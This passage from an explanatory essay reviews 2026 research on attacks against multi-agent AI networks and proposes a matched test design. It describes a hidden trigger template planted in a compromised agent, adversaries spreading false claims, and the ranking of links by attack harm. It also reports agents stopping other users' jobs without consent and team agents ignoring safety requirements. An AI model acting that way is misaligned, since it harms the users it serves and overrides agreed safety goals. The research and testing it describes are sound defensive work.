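Yang and colleagues cite this experiment as direct evidence of an effect that combination creates. The effect does come from combining the two pieces of text, but they combine inside one agent. A single agent with the hidden template might behave the same way on receiving the phrase, but the experiment did not test this. Someone who blames the members could therefore argue that the problem is one compromised agent and that the network only delivers its trigger.

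The delivery was also artificial. A simple formula decided where each part of the request went, and the optimisation could adjust how strongly the phrase attracted a request to the compromised agent. A real attacker may not have that influence over the routing. Arif and colleagues also counted an attack as successful when the agent wrote a special marker word, so the success rates don't measure harm.

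### Changing the shape and cutting the links

Another approach is to keep the agents the same and change which of them can talk to each other. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2025 study NetSafe found that a network's shape affects how far an attack spreads. If the agents and the attack were the same in each network, the members alone can't explain that difference.

The number of attackers may matter more than the shape of the network, though. In one experiment in *Colosseum* (2026), agents had to schedule meetings while several adversaries repeated the same false claim about a colleague, for example that it was away all week. The experiment covered six kinds of network, from a chain to one in which every agent could talk to every other. In most of them, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries. The quality of the schedule depended less on their number,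 so a lie can spread widely without much harming the group's work. When each adversary lied about a different colleague, the lies spread less but harmed the schedule more.

*MESA* (2026) describes a method that uses the network's shape and the flow of work to rank the links between agents by how much harm an attack on each could do. The ranking doesn't require any results from attacks on that system. When the researchers measured attack success for each link, a few links accounted for much of the impact.

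This finding is useful to both sides. It shows that two links between equally capable agents can carry very different risks, which a test of the agents alone would miss. But it suggests that a company may get much of the benefit by applying ordinary controls to a few links. In the finance office, the obvious link to control is the one from the supervisor to the executor.

Experiments that remove links need careful interpretation, since a link may matter only because of the agent at the end of it. Cutting off the executor would stop every fraudulent payment, but mainly because the executor is the only agent that can pay, so every legitimate payment would stop too.

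### Groups that do worse without an attacker

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of agents with a single agent doing the same work for the same people, with no attacker involved. In each of 77 scenarios, several users made competing requests for a limited resource, and either one coordinator served them all or each user had a separate agent.

The scenarios covered four environments. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use, programmers competed to get code changes into a release, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of people arranged meals and trips. Separate agents did worse in all four, even when they could message each other. The table shows the results for two models in the first three environments. The budget and release figures are percentages of the best possible result, and the clinic figures are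 the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Environment | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

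Some of these failures depended on the size of the group. As teams sharing the AI budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Other failures depended on the model. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents in the same environment never did. Testing the network with only one model could therefore miss a problem that appears with another.

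The successful remedies are also split between the two sides. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what they heard from relatives. This raised the Opus 5 team's result from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%, although the coordinator might also have improved with those instructions. For meals and trips, they changed the software. Agents often placed orders before reading a waiting message about somebody's request, so they blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% without it.

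Exchanging messages didn't always help. In the budget environment, Opus 5 agents that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7% of the best result. At the clinic, where agents could also leave notes on patients' records, those without messages scored 81% and those with them 70% in matched runs. Removing links can therefore improve or ruin a group's work, even with the same model.

The coordinator benefited from receiving every user's request directly, as well as from being a single agent. This affects how to interpret the clinic results, because most of the gap disappeared for three of the five models when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call.

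The study shows that a group of capable agents can fail its users even when nobody attacks it, but it provides little evidence about how the group would respond to an attack. An attacker might exploit agents that act before reading their messages, but a worm might spread poorly through a team in which most agents never do anything.

### A safety goal that nobody owned

Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the program could treat at most 14 without exceeding the budget.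 It couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model as the single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so better models don't always make worse teams. These results show that a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model on its own.

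Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as outside their job. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to fix anything that broke them.

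The same model behaved differently in a team, which supports the view that the network needs attention. But the researchers chose the sepsis task partly because an earlier study had found a gap there, so the size of the gap may not be typical. They tested only Anthropic's models and, like Paliskara and colleagues, included no attacker.

### One attack on three systems

Researchers could settle the disagreement for a particular attack by running it on a single agent with all the tools, on the full network, and on the same agents with the links between them removed. The single agent needs all the tools because otherwise it might seem to resist an attack that it was only unable to carry out.

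The version without links is necessary because a network gives an attacker more targets. Suppose an attack fools one agent 20% of the time. If five agents each see it and make independent decisions, at least one is fooled 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time, even if they never communicate. A comparison between one agent and the network would mistake this for an effect of interaction. Here are some possible results, counting a run as a success for the attacker if any agent does the harmful act:

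| Single agent | Five agents without links | Full network | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 67% | More targets, but no sign that interaction matters |
| 20% | 67% | 90% | Interaction amplifies the attack |
| 20% | 67% | 30% | Interaction protects the agents |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | The attack needs the combination |

The table assumes that every agent receives the attack and has the tools to do the damage. In a network like the finance office, only the executor can pay, so in the version without links the researchers would also have to deliver the attack directly to the executor. Otherwise they would learn only that the fraudster's text never reached it. They would also need to measure how much legitimate work the agents complete, since an attack can fail simply because the agents get nothing done.

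Removing one link at a time would then show which links produce the effect. Collusion and vote-rigging would still need separate tests that keep the group together, because they require more than one agent.

Researchers already compare the ordinary performance of single agents and groups under matched conditions. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) gave both the same tools, answer format and logging on ten benchmarks. With GPT-4.1, at most one of six group designs beat the single agent on average accuracy, and the other five trailed it by about 3 to 11 percentage points. A security test could use the same method with an attack added.

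Such tests require a lot of computation, however. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Their usual 20 repetitions would take about 68 billion, and adding attacks or removing links would require further runs.

The membership should also change during the test. Yang and colleagues want evaluations to include independently managed agents and to follow them from admission to removal. In the restaurant's network, researchers might let a new supplier's agent join halfway through, revoke its access after an attack, and then let the same attacker reapply under a new name. They could repeat this with the links removed to see how much of the damage depended on the newcomer's messages to other agents. They would also have to keep watching the other agents after the newcomer had left, because its messages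 might still be in their memories.
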